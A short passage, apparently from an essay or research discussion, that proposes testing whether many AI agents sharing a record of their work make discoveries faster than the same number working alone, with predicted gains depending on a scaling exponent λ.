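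If AI grows as a society of learners, progress should depend on how many agents there are and how well they use one another's results. A company could test this by giving ten times as many agents a shared record of their work and enough computing power to test their ideas. Discoveries should then rise about 5.6-fold if λ is 0.75 and 2.5-fold if it is 0.4. If the agents found no more than the same number working separately, sharing would have added nothing, and most comparisons of agent teams with single agents on equal budgets already suggest this. The records on EinsteinArena suggest that sharing does help, but they come without a comparison to agents working separately.
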